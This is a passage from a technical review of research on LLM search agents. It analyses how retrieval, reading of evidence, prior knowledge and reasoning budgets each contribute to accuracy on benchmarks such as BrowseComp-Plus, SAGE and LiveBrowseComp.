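In *CoSearch*, Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested a less complete form of perfect evidence. They trained small agents to answer questions from Wikipedia, using seven standard question sets that are easier than BrowseComp. For each query, a retriever found 50 passages and the agent saw five. In the oracle version, any of the 50 passages that contained the correct answer moved to the top. If none did, the agent saw the usual five.

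The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The oracle raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's score from 0.546 to 0.626, a relative gain of 14.7%, and a 3-billion-parameter agent's score from 0.440 to 0.558, a relative gain of 26.8%.

Zeng and colleagues say that most errors in such agents come from retrieval. The oracle result neither establishes nor refutes this. The oracle closes only about a fifth of the gap to a perfect score for either agent, but it can't supply a passage that the retriever left out of the 50, and it doesn't promote a passage that only supplies a name needed for the next query. Some of the remaining loss may also come from correct answers that use different words. The experiment measures the value of better ranking within one set of candidates, which is much narrower than the value of perfect search.

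CoSearch tries to capture some of that value by training the agent together with a ranker, a language model that chooses five of the 50 passages. The ranker earns rewards for placing passages with the answer near the top and for helping the agent answer correctly. This raised F1 to 0.568 for the larger agent and 0.471 for the smaller one, about a quarter of the oracle's gain for each. Most of the smaller agent's improvement came from having a ranker at all, since its F1 already reached 0.460 with a ranker trained separately.

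The ranker has 7 billion parameters and writes out an analysis of the passages before choosing. When it works with the 3-billion-parameter agent, it is the larger of the two language models. The search tool is doing some of the reasoning, and a researcher who swapped retrievers to measure the effect of gathering would count the benefit of that reasoning as better gathering.

### When keyword search wins

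The best retriever on BrowseComp-Plus may not be the best elsewhere. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 1,200 questions about scientific papers in four broad fields and a collection of about 200,000 papers to search. Half the questions describe a single paper by details such as its year, its number of references, a result in one of its figures, and the works it cites. The other half are open-ended requests for background reading.

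The agent was DR Tulu, an open research model. On the questions with a single target, it found the right paper 81.2% of the time with BM25, but only 63.0% and 49.3% with two embedding retrievers. On the open-ended questions, the better embedding retriever scored slightly higher than BM25 (33.0% against 30.7%). This score measures how many of the relevant papers the agent found, giving extra weight to the most relevant ones.

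Hu and colleagues attribute BM25's lead partly to DR Tulu's queries, which are often strings of keywords rather than sentences. But BM25 also led by 35.0% to 17.5% when they tested Search-R1, which writes queries in ordinary language, so keyword queries can't be the whole explanation. The documents probably matter too, since SAGE's papers are about twice as long as the documents in BrowseComp-Plus and their useful details are more spread out. For 86.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, the first 512 tokens of at least one document contain the answer, which suits a retriever that represents mainly the start of a text. The SAGE questions also contain titles and other exact details that favour word matching.

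Hu and colleagues then changed the documents instead of the retriever. They prefixed each paper with its publication details and eight keywords chosen by a language model. With five results per search, BM25's score rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, while the embedding retrievers gained less than two points. As in CoSearch, search improved because a language model did some of the work in advance.

### Do short answers make reading too easy?

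A natural objection to the BrowseComp-Plus results is that the benchmark makes reading easy by design. Its answers are short, so a model that receives the right pages should usually succeed. Chen and colleagues also made the task easier by removing questions that annotators could not answer from the documents, along with 13 whose answers were ambiguous. Both problems are common in real research.

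The objection is largely right about how far the results extend. GPT-4.1's score of 93.5% with oracle evidence shows that the model could extract these answers from a handful of relevant pages, but is weak evidence about whether it could weigh conflicting studies or write a sound review. SAGE doesn't fill this gap, because it scores the papers an agent finds rather than the conclusions the agent draws. An answer to a single-target question counts as correct if the target paper appears anywhere in the agent's citations, and DR Tulu returned about 40 references per question in its best run.

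How well a model read the documents still made some difference on BrowseComp-Plus. With the same embedding retriever, Anthropic's Opus 4 and the open model gpt-oss-120b found similar shares of the supporting documents, 51% and 53%, but answered 36% and 43% of the questions correctly. Opus 4 cited more of the supporting documents it had found than gpt-oss-120b did, so its lower accuracy doesn't seem to come from overlooking them. GPT-4.1 also failed on 6.5% of the questions with oracle evidence, and annotators confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer each of those questions.

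Despite the objection, the comparison between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B also holds for this kind of task. Both models had the same easy reading to do, and most of the difference between them appeared only when they had to search. On tasks that remain hard after retrieval, such as combining many sources, the split between search and reasoning could be quite different. Chen and colleagues leave open how to evaluate long reports on complex and ambiguous questions.

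## Where failed runs go wrong

Swapping the retriever shows how much an agent would gain from better search, but not why a particular run failed. To study why runs fail, Liu and Zhu followed six agents through all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Every agent had a tool for opening a document in full and the same embedding retriever, which returned up to 512 tokens from each of five documents. A run ended without an answer if it reached 128 turns, reached 150 minutes, or filled the model's context window.

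| Agent | Accuracy | Recall | Searches per question (median) | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 12.8% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 9.8% |

Recall here covers only the documents that contain the answer. Retrieval gaps are errors in runs that found none of these documents, and utilization gaps are errors in runs that found at least one. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6–64.1% of the errors for five of the agents and 48% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6's accuracy was within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, so two agents with nearly the same score can need different fixes.

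These shares include runs that never produced an answer, which makes a large difference for two agents. If we count only runs that ended in an answer, the retrieval share of errors falls from 57% to 39% for Tongyi-DeepResearch and from 48% to 24% for Kimi K2.6. These two agents often ran out of room or time before answering when they lacked the evidence, and they usually had at least some of the evidence when they gave a wrong answer.

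Depending on the agent, 55–67% of retrieval gaps came from runs that found no supporting documents, not even one about the question's clues. These runs searched in the wrong direction from the start.

The utilization gaps are harder to interpret because a document counts as retrieved once it appears in the search results, even if the agent never opens it. In 71% of Kimi K2.6's utilization gaps, the run had retrieved every answer-bearing document, which suggests that the agent failed to integrate the evidence. But the agents typically opened only one to three documents per question, so some may never have seen the decisive text.

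Liu and Zhu also found that about a fifth of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers closely resembled the correct ones, and they suggest that fixing the format would make these answers correct. That may be too optimistic, because their measure compares characters and would treat 1987 as a near match for 1988.

### Why the queries matter

Because the agents shared a retriever, the spread of about 26 points in their recall has to come almost entirely from their queries. (A formatting mismatch stopped about 11% of Tongyi-DeepResearch's searches from reaching the retriever, but this doesn't affect the agents at either end of the range.)

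gpt-oss-120b found the least even though it sent the most queries. 5% of its queries were nearly identical to the one before, compared with at most 1.5% for the other agents. GLM 5.1 often sent two or more queries together and read all the results before deciding what to do next. Kimi K2.6 sent its queries one at a time, changed direction more than any other agent, and reached almost the same recall, so more than one way of searching seems to work well.

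The spread only shows why the six agents differed from each other, so a better retriever might well have helped all of them.

Across the six agents, accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of supporting documents found within 25 searches (a correlation of 1 would put the agents on a straight line), but only 0.16 with the amount of text in the agent's context. Liu and Zhu resampled the questions 10,000 times and got a range of 0.96 to 1.00 for the first correlation, so it doesn't depend on a lucky choice of questions. But every resample contains the same six agents, and a seventh could fall well off the line. A more capable model would also probably both search and reason better, which could explain part of the correlation.

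The earlier comparisons of agents on the same question are stronger evidence, because question difficulty can't explain the differences between agents. Agents that found a document containing the answer were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. Adjusting for recall removed 56–60% of each stronger agent's lead over gpt-oss-120b.

The product formula gives a similar figure for the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. GLM 5.1 found at least one answer-bearing document for 86% of the questions, and gpt-oss-120b for 60%. Assuming neither was ever right without such a document, GLM 5.1 answered correctly on 86% of the questions where it found one, and gpt-oss-120b on 64%. By Shapley values, gathering accounts for 20 points of the 36-point gap in accuracy, or 55%, and integration for the other 16. This probably understates gathering's share, because gpt-oss-120b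 often found only some of the answer-bearing documents, and the calculation treats the resulting errors as poor integration.

GPT-4o scored 87.5% when given oracle evidence, which set the joint ceiling. GLM 5.1 scored 13 points below that ceiling, and gpt-oss-120b almost 50 points below. GPT-4o scored 87.4% with only the answer-bearing documents, so the other supporting documents made almost no difference to its score. The newer GPT-5.4 has passed the ceiling by doing its own searching.

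### Searches that add nothing

Failed runs tend to be long. Liu and Zhu divided runs into episodes, each consisting of one search and any documents the agent opened before the next search. Depending on the agent, 78–94% of episodes brought in no new supporting document. Failed runs had 1.9 to 2.9 times as many episodes as successful ones, but on average their last new evidence arrived at most seven episodes later. After finding their last new evidence, failed runs kept searching for three to six times as long as successful ones did.

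Stopping the agents sooner would mostly save money. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86–92% of each agent's correct answers, provided that stopping early didn't change what the agent answered. It would not have produced the answer in the 48–64% of failed runs where the agent never found a document containing it. In those runs, the agent had good reason to keep searching but needed different queries.

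Some searches that seem wasted may also have been useful. In the moss question, a search showing that Thomas Reddy wrote a different book would rule out a wrong candidate, but it would count as adding nothing because no document about Reddy supports the correct answer.

In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) studied the same pattern in seven agents, using BrowseComp-Plus as well as one set of news questions and one of legal questions. On all three, recall rose quickly and then levelled off, while searches increasingly returned documents the agent had already seen.

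For BrowseComp-Plus, they also measured when each agent could have answered. At every step they copied the run and asked the copy for an answer, while the original continued undisturbed. Four of the agents came close to their final accuracy after several steps and gained little from the rest. A fifth also reached its final level early, but tended to stop once it had the right answer. The other two, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi-DeepResearch, kept improving throughout their runs.

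Soudani and colleagues then built a controller to interrupt stagnant runs. It tracks how many of the latest documents are new, how much the latest query differs from the one before, how many of the question's clues the agent has covered, and whether the search is still on topic. Based on this information, a language model lets the agent continue, suggests a new direction or tells it to answer.

One question concerned an actress who was prosecuted over a play in the early 1970s. Without the controller, Tongyi-DeepResearch sent generic queries for 89 steps and found none of the needed documents. When the controller was added, it inferred that the country was probably under political repression at the time. It tried Turkey without success, then Greece under the military junta, which returned five of the key documents at once. The retriever could have found these documents earlier, but only with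 a query based on that inference.

The controller raised Tongyi-DeepResearch's accuracy from 37.9% to 47.9% and cut its searches from 78 to 34 per question. Some of that gain may come from the controller's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could be better at choosing a direction than Tongyi-DeepResearch's own 30-billion-parameter model. Two of the other agents already ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gained about 3.5 points each, which is probably a better estimate of what monitoring the run adds on its own.

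Stopping a run also has risks. In another run, Tongyi-DeepResearch had essentially identified the right film and was checking it when the controller prompted it to finish. Its final answer did not name the film.

### Evidence that the agent never reads

An agent can also fail by finding the right document but never reading the relevant part. Sometimes the search tool is responsible, since many tools retrieve whole pages but pass only selected passages to the agent. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) traces useful passages through such a tool on BrowseComp-Plus. Of the passages that supported the answer or one of the clues and reached the final selection stage, 42.7% never reached the agent. Later searches recovered only a minority of those initially left out. Document-level recall would still count the pages as found.

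In other cases the agent has the right page in its results and doesn't open it. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) tested how much this hurts performance on questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. The agents received short snippets from five passages and could open any passage in full. With its reasoning effort set to minimal, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini often answered from the snippets alone. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets, it opened no passages for 617 of 1,000 questions.

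Roh and Han added READ-GATE, a rule that rejects an answer if the agent hasn't opened any passage and prompts it to open one. They kept the model, retriever and reasoning effort the same. The full experiment has 12,000 runs, covering 1,000 questions from each of three sets under four conditions. The table shows the two conditions that isolate the rule's effect.

| Question set | Without the rule | With READ-GATE | Gain in points |
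|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.6% | 82.8% | 3.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64.4% | 69.7% | 5.3 |
| MuSiQue | 34.2% | 43.6% | 9.4 |

Nearly all the gain came from questions that the agent would otherwise have answered without reading. Accuracy on those questions rose by 15 to 20 points.

The rule did not help when gpt-5-mini used medium reasoning effort. In smaller tests of 100 questions per set, accuracy stayed the same on HotpotQA and fell by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 on MuSiQue. At that setting the agent usually read passages without being told to, and the extra demands could use up its limited number of steps. READ-GATE therefore helps agents that skip reading, and the tests don't show whether the strongest current agents do this.

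However, models don't always read more when they reason more. When Roh and Han gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash an allowance for hidden reasoning, it became more likely to answer without opening a passage on all three question sets, and its accuracy fell. On MuSiQue, the share of questions it answered this way rose by 43 percentage points.

In a further test of whether READ-GATE helps merely by giving the model more text, the program inserted the full text of the top-ranked passage instead of requiring the agent to open one. This changed accuracy by −0.1 points on HotpotQA, −7.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and +3.9 on MuSiQue, well short of READ-GATE's gains.

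Roh and Han think the agent benefits from choosing to read, but at least part of the difference has simpler explanations. The inserted text looked like a message from the user, and the model sometimes replied by thanking the user and asking what to do next instead of answering. The program also always supplied the top-ranked passage, whereas an agent that had to open a passage chose the top-ranked one only half the time, so the agent may simply have picked better passages.

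An unread passage can count as a failure of gathering or of integration, depending on the definition. Under Liu and Zhu's rule it is a utilization gap, because the document appeared in the results. Under the definitions used here it is closer to a failure of gathering, because the text never reached the model and READ-GATE fixed the problem without improving the model's reasoning.

### The main failure changes with the task

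Answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions are unusually hard to search for, so the mix of errors found there may differ on other benchmarks. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, on BrowseComp-Plus, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The study evaluated Sieve, a search tool that lets an agent restrict a query to parts of a page, such as its title, and combine conditions with AND, OR and NOT. Sieve lists the sections of each page it finds, and the agent opens only the ones it selects.

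Wrong answers fall into three groups. In a retrieval failure, none of the needed pages appeared in the search results. In a selection failure, at least one needed page appeared, but the agent opened none. In a synthesis failure, the agent opened at least one needed page and still answered incorrectly.

On BrowseComp-Plus, retrieval failures were the most common, affecting 42.7–46.5% of all questions. On the two Wikipedia sets, synthesis failures were the most common, affecting 48.2–60.1%. Each range covers both Sieve and an ordinary search tool that returns whole pages, so the most common failure depended on the questions and documents rather than on the tool.

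The synthesis figures are probably too high. An answer had to match the reference exactly, so a correct answer in different words could count as a failure. A question that needed two pages also counted as a synthesis failure if the agent opened one and never found the other. Still, complete retrieval failures were rare on the Wikipedia sets, where at least one needed page appeared in the results for about 95% of questions.

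Sieve reduced selection failures on all three collections. On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy rose from 34.7% with ordinary keyword search to 37.2% with Sieve, and the agent read about a third less text. Some selection failures remained. For one question about a mosque, the search results included three of the four needed pages, but the agent instead opened parts of a list of the world's largest mosques and named the wrong mosque.

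The share of errors due to retrieval gaps also varies with the task in other comparisons. When Liu and Zhu ran four of their agents on 200 of the original BrowseComp questions with live web search, that share rose to 68–88%. They had no marked documents to check against, so a language model judged whether each run had found enough evidence.

Zhou and colleagues labelled each failed run by the earliest point at which it became unrecoverable. Failures to find a sound direction accounted for about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp but only about 6% on GAIA, a test of tasks for a general-purpose assistant. On GAIA, more runs failed while putting the answer together.

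Zhou and colleagues also offer a partial explanation. They ran each question five times and compared the queries. By the third round of searching, runs on BrowseComp shared only 16% of their query words on average, while runs on GAIA still shared more than 54%. BrowseComp questions seem to leave more directions open, which gives an agent more chances to choose a wrong one.

### Why another count blames reasoning

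Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that using evidence is a bigger problem than retrieving it. They collected 1,243 failed runs from eight agents on five sets of search questions, including BrowseComp, and assigned each run a single main cause. Only 22.8% failed because the agent never searched for the key evidence. In the largest group, 27.2%, the agent mishandled its candidate answers, for instance by settling on one too early.

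Much of the disagreement comes from what the two studies counted. Liu and Zhu checked whether the decisive evidence was present at the end of the run. Liang and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that led to the failure, and an early reasoning mistake can keep the agent from finding that evidence. The agent that looked for a state bird in India, for example, has a retrieval gap, but its first serious mistake was misreading a clue.

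Liang and colleagues' own figures fit this reading. The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text of only 25% of the failed runs, and even among the runs that mishandled their candidates, the share was 36%. Some of the other runs may have retrieved the answer in a different form, but many of these agents probably reasoned badly and then failed to find the evidence.

Liang and colleagues' sample probably contains too few pure search failures, because they kept only failures whose cause an annotator could identify from the record of the run. A document that the agent never found may leave no trace in that record, unlike one it misread. One annotator labelled each run, and the causes can be hard to tell apart. Wang, Feng and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of successful runs, so a mistake in a failed run isn't necessarily what made it fail.

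A repair experiment gives more direct evidence about early mistakes. Liang and colleagues took 213 runs in which Kimi K2.6 had answered a LiveBrowseComp question incorrectly. A second model, which didn't know the correct answers, located the critical mistake in each run and wrote advice on how to proceed. Kimi K2.6 then resumed from that point with the advice and corrected 17.4% of the runs, compared with 9.4% when it started again from scratch and 5.6% when it resumed from the same point with only a general reminder to think carefully. The search tools were the same throughout, so the improvement came from specific advice about what to do next, though most runs still failed.

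## What the model already knew

A newer agent can beat an older one because its model learned more in training, even if it doesn't search or reason better. In the formula A = h·u + (1 − h)·g, remembering the answer raises g, the chance of success without the evidence. Remembering only a good candidate to search for raises h, the chance of finding the evidence, so it looks like better gathering.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of prior knowledge by testing models on two versions of a small encyclopedia. The facts connecting the entries were the same in both, but one version used real names and the other used invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, became Caleb Ardent. If a model scored higher on the real version, the gap therefore came from what it already knew about the names. With no documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real version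 and almost nothing on the invented one. A single search widened this gap slightly, while alternating between search and reasoning narrowed it by 5 points for GPT-5-mini and 10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gap disappeared when the models received the documents they needed, mixed with some irrelevant ones.

In that experiment, prior knowledge helped the models find documents but did not help them read those documents. Some of this help may have come from the retriever, which used GPT-5-mini to index the documents and could also have recognised the real names. Familiar names can also help with reading. In *MemoReason* (2026), replacing the names in a supplied document lowered several models' accuracy, by around 10% on questions that required inference.

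### Three tests on BrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* ran three tests in 2026 of how much search agents rely on prior knowledge. The first was a closed-book test scored by pass@4, the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one of four attempts. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored highest at 44.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro lowest at 20.4%.

Varied guesses can raise a model's pass@4 score. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). MiniMax M2.5's accuracy on a single attempt could be from 11% to 44.5%, depending on how many of its four attempts succeeded on each question it solved.

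Models can also answer closed-book questions correctly without remembering the answer. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) gave nine models 200 questions about news from the last two months of 2025, which was too recent for their training data. Without search, the models answered 3.5–21.5% correctly. When asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several models inferred from the CIA's history of covert operations that it was responsible.

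In the second test, with the supporting documents removed, average pass@4 was 6.2% with search and 26.1% without. All six models did worse with search, and MiniMax M2.5 fell furthest, from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The third test traced queries in runs where the supporting documents were available. More than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and this share passed 60% late in the runs. When a search returned evidence for the answer, that evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

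The team concludes that agents largely guess from memory and search for confirmation, and that their searching breaks down when no confirmation is available.

### Guessing and checking

Guessing first can be a sound way to search, especially on BrowseComp, where answers are hard to find but easy to check. On the state-bird question that led GLM 5.1 to India, Liu and Zhu found that Kimi K2.6 succeeded by guessing US states and their capitals and testing them against the clues until it arrived at Idaho. Most of those queries would presumably count as starting from the model's own ideas.

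The method works less well when there is no short list of candidates. Another question depended on identifying the author of a 2020 article. Kimi K2.6 instead guessed at the final answer, trying "Animal Crossing" and "patience" among others, and used 90 searches without finding the author. GLM 5.1 identified the author and needed 37 searches.

A query based on the model's own idea may not contain the right answer. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent named the correct answer before any search result contained it. In most of their synthetic question sets, this happened in about 9–26% of successful runs.

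Prior knowledge seems to do more harm when the agent never checks it. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1,350 runs to show which search results supported each later query and each part of the answer. It then scored the runs on how well the evidence was organised, how many of the question's clues they covered, and how much unsupported prior knowledge the agent used. The table shows how often a correct run outscored an incorrect one by the same agent (0.5 is chance), on two sets of questions whose clues an agent can check separately.

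| Unsupported prior knowledge counted | WebWalker | DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.779 | 0.830 |
| Anywhere in the run | 0.777 | 0.769 |
| Only where it fed into the answer | 0.840 | 0.856 |

Counting every unsupported guess made the score no better at identifying correct runs, and on DeepSearchQA it made the score worse. Counting only the guesses that contributed to the answer improved it on both sets. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that guessing is harmless if the agent checks the guess properly. But in one run, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars, and kept collecting material about him even though the pages it retrieved contradicted the question.

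The test with missing documents is also harsher than an ordinary search, because the agent has no way of knowing that the useful ones are gone. Suppose that a guess has a 40% chance of being right, and that a search would normally confirm a correct guess 80% of the time and never confirm a wrong one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the guess is right falls to:

0.4 × 0.2 ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) = 12%

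An agent that drops its guess at this point is reasoning well, although in this test it may be giving up a correct answer.

The instructions also differed, with the closed-book prompt telling models to commit to their best guess and the default search prompt telling them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. Some of the 20-point drop may therefore come from agents following instructions. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because the two Kimi models also fell sharply with a different search prompt.

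### Success without the evidence

Liu and Zhu's agents were right only 2.2% of the time when they missed the documents containing the answer. The closed-book average of 26.1% comes from a different situation, so the two figures don't conflict.

The main difference is probably that Liu and Zhu left the documents in the collection. An agent that remembered the right answer could search for it and find a document containing it, so its run would count as one with evidence. The runs without evidence would mostly come from agents that had no good guess. When the documents are missing, an agent with a correct guess can't find support for it, so its run stays in the group without evidence.

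The number of attempts also affects these scores. Liu and Zhu gave each agent one attempt per question and reported 2.2%. A pass@4 of 6.2% corresponds to a single-attempt accuracy between 1.6% and 6.2%, which is consistent with their result. The closed-book figure of 26.1% corresponds to at least 6.5%, so the number of attempts alone can't explain the gap between 26.1% and 2.2%.

The studies also shared only three models, which did not include MiniMax M2.5, the model with by far the highest closed-book score. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that although their figure shows that agents rarely succeed without finding the evidence, it doesn't show how much prior knowledge helped them find it.

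### Questions about the last 90 days

To reduce the role of memory, *LiveBrowseComp* introduces a benchmark of 335 questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was made. Question writers started from recent entries in databases of news, films, games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and left out widely reported events. Reviewers rejected a question if older pages could replace the recent ones, or if any of three testers solved it within 30 minutes.

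Every model scored below 2% closed-book. With search, the 11 models scored 28.0–43.2%, compared with 51.4–77.3% on BrowseComp (averages over four attempts, not pass@4). The team describes the drop from BrowseComp as roughly 25–40 points, but the published scores give a drop of 23–36 points for ten models and only 14 for DeepSeek v3.2.

The new questions don't seem inherently harder. People who had not helped write them solved 31%, compared with 30% of the BrowseComp questions, and took similar amounts of time. On BrowseComp, the agents solved a cluster of questions in very few steps, as they might if they already suspected the answer. This cluster largely disappeared on the new benchmark.

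However, remembered answers are probably not the only cause of the drop. If they were, the models with the highest closed-book scores should have lost the most. MiniMax M2.5's closed-book score was almost twice GLM 5.1's, but it lost 32 points and GLM 5.1 lost 34. Recent, obscure pages may also be harder to reach through the one search service the agents used.

Prior knowledge can help on the new benchmark even when a model has not memorized the answer. One question asks for the title of a film made by two companies, one named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. A model that can supply the term "zero-based budgeting" has a good first query, even without any knowledge of the film.

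Replacing real names with fictional ones is another way to keep agents from relying on prior knowledge. *MemGym* (2026) includes a test of whether agents retain what they find over a long task. In a pilot with real names, agents scored 0.70–0.85 even with no memory of earlier steps, because the model could answer from prior knowledge. After the designers switched to fictional names and fixed some other problems, the average fell to 0.113.

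### Comparing model generations

Prior knowledge matters most for this subject when researchers compare an older model with a newer one on a fixed set of questions. The *LiveBrowseComp* scores include three such pairs:

| | Gain on BrowseComp | Gain on the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 to V4 Pro | 10.0 points | 0.7 points |
| GLM 5.0 to 5.1 | 9.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |

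The average gain is 6.9 points on BrowseComp and 2.4 on the new benchmark. We would expect this difference if part of the progress on BrowseComp came from knowing more. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only three pairs, and with 335 questions each score has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points.

The team also argues that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict how well models search. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. But much of the change in ranking comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rises from last place to sixth. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.92. BrowseComp may therefore still rank most models well but exaggerate the gains from one generation to the next.

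Subtracting each model's closed-book score overcorrects for prior knowledge. Suppose two models both have h = 0.5 and u = 0.8, but g is 0.1 for the older one and 0.3 for the newer one. Accuracy rises from 45% to 55%, entirely because of prior knowledge. If g is also the closed-book score, subtracting it leaves 35 points for the older model and 25 for the newer one. The newer model then appears worse at searching, when it only needed search for fewer questions.

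The same effect appears in real comparisons. Search added 28.5 points to MiniMax M2.5's pass@4 on BrowseComp and 49.4 to DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Much of that difference arises because MiniMax M2.5 could already answer more of the questions without search. As a share of the questions each model failed closed-book, the gains are 51% for MiniMax M2.5 and 62% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Researchers can also limit the effect of prior knowledge by keeping the model that writes the answer the same. In *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026), one model divides a question into parts, a second searches for information on each part, and a third writes the answer from the resulting reports. Upgrading the first model raised accuracy by about 11 points, while upgrading the second raised it by about 2.6. Because the third model never changed, the upgraded models couldn't simply answer from memory. But the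 first model could still use its knowledge to choose better questions, so the 11-point gain may reflect both better planning and broader knowledge.

A fairer comparison would test both generations on events more recent than either model's training data. The questions have to be replaced regularly, since facts that were new in early 2026 may be in the training data of later models. Zhang and colleagues plan to update theirs every quarter. Tests of automated research have a similar problem when the method a newer model is supposed to invent is already in its training data.

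Deng and colleagues report a BrowseComp score of 91.2% for Kimi K3, while Kimi K2.6 scored 62.4% on the same benchmark in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments. The two studies managed the agents' context differently, which explains some of the gap. Without results for both models on fresh questions, we can't tell how much of the rest came from better searching and how much from broader knowledge.

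## Longer reasoning and better notes

An agent can also improve at run time, without new training or a new retriever, if it reasons for longer, searches more or keeps better notes. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have a reasoning-effort setting, and at higher settings they write more reasoning before they act or answer. The effort comparison described earlier comes from a larger 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, who ran two sizes of gpt-oss on BrowseComp-Plus at each setting with the same embedding retriever.

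| Model and effort | Accuracy | Recall | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20B, low | 13.4% | 17.4% | 1.9 |
| 20B, medium | 29.9% | 41.3% | 13.6 |
| 20B, high | 34.6% | 49.3% | 23.9 |
| 120B, low | 24.9% | 22.5% | 2.2 |
| 120B, medium | 37.6% | 43.5% | 9.6 |
| 120B, high | 42.9% | 52.6% | 18.4 |

Both models searched far more at higher effort, so their scores don't show how much they would have gained by reasoning longer about the same documents.

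For the 20B model, recall grew faster than accuracy. If recall were the same as h, this would mean that gathering accounted for the whole gain and integration became slightly worse, but recall counts documents rather than questions, and the models could answer some questions without all the documents. At low effort, the 120B model's accuracy was higher than its recall.

*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) repeated the test with the 20B model and got similar results, with accuracies of 15.2%, 32.9% and 36.0%. With oracle evidence, the model answered 90.4% of the questions. Running it at low effort with the same evidence would show how much of the gain comes from better reading.

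The team also translated the supporting documents into other languages while leaving the questions in English. At high effort, the model then made 14 times as many searches as it had at low effort with the original documents, but it answered no more of the questions, about 15%. It still answered about 80% when given the translated documents directly. More effort therefore didn't make up for a retriever that struggled to match English queries to foreign text.

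### Changing one budget at a time

A clean test would combine several limits on reasoning with several fixed numbers of searches. The 2026 experiments mostly vary one of the two, and they don't always hold the other constant.

*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of 100 hard search questions about Korea, includes a test that raised only the limit on searches, from 10 to 20. With the higher limit, Gemma-4-31B-it answered one fewer question correctly and another model answered four more. A higher limit helps only the runs that would have reached the old one, and Gemma-4-31B-it averaged 8.1 searches when it was wrong and 5.2 when it was right.

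In *Proof of Time* (2026), agents made judgements about scientific work from a frozen set of documents. Most models improved greatly when the limit rose from 15 messages to 50. Extra messages allow both more reasoning and more reading of the same documents, so this test doesn't separate the effects of the two either.

Other experiments changed only the reasoning. *DeepTool* (2026) varied how much a tool-using model could write before each step. Accuracy rose with the allowance and then levelled off. A very small allowance was sometimes worse than none, because it cut the reasoning short. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) found that an agent that chooses experiments performed almost the same with extended thinking off as with it set to high. But the agent had to state a reason for every experiment, so it did some reasoning even with the setting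 off.

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports lower accuracy in runs with more reasoning and more retrieved text. This is weak evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy, since hard questions are likely to produce both long runs and wrong answers.

Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, set separate hard limits on tool calls and on the text an agent could write. Before each step, their controller scores searching, splitting the question into parts, and answering by the estimated progress each would bring relative to the budget it would use. The controller favors searching less as the budget runs down. After the search, a second stage may correct the answer.

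Most of the improvement came from controlling the search. The second stage helped mainly when the agent had already found adequate evidence, which is consistent with the product formula. But Fang and colleagues deliberately limited that stage to fixing errors of form, such as "yes" for "no", without calling the model again. We can therefore infer little from its small effect about how much it would help to think longer about the evidence.

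The two budgets are also hard to separate in principle. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) points out that every extra tool call returns text that the model has to process.

### What happens as the context fills

In the ordinary loop, everything the agent reads and writes stays in its context, and hard questions lead to long runs. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly, it averaged 35 tool calls on BrowseComp and 61 on the harder questions of *LoHoSearch* (2026).

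A longer context can make a model worse at reasoning with evidence, even when it can still find that evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) padded 1,000 exam problems with irrelevant text until each was 30,000 tokens long. Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model, could still repeat all the relevant text exactly for 970 of them, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

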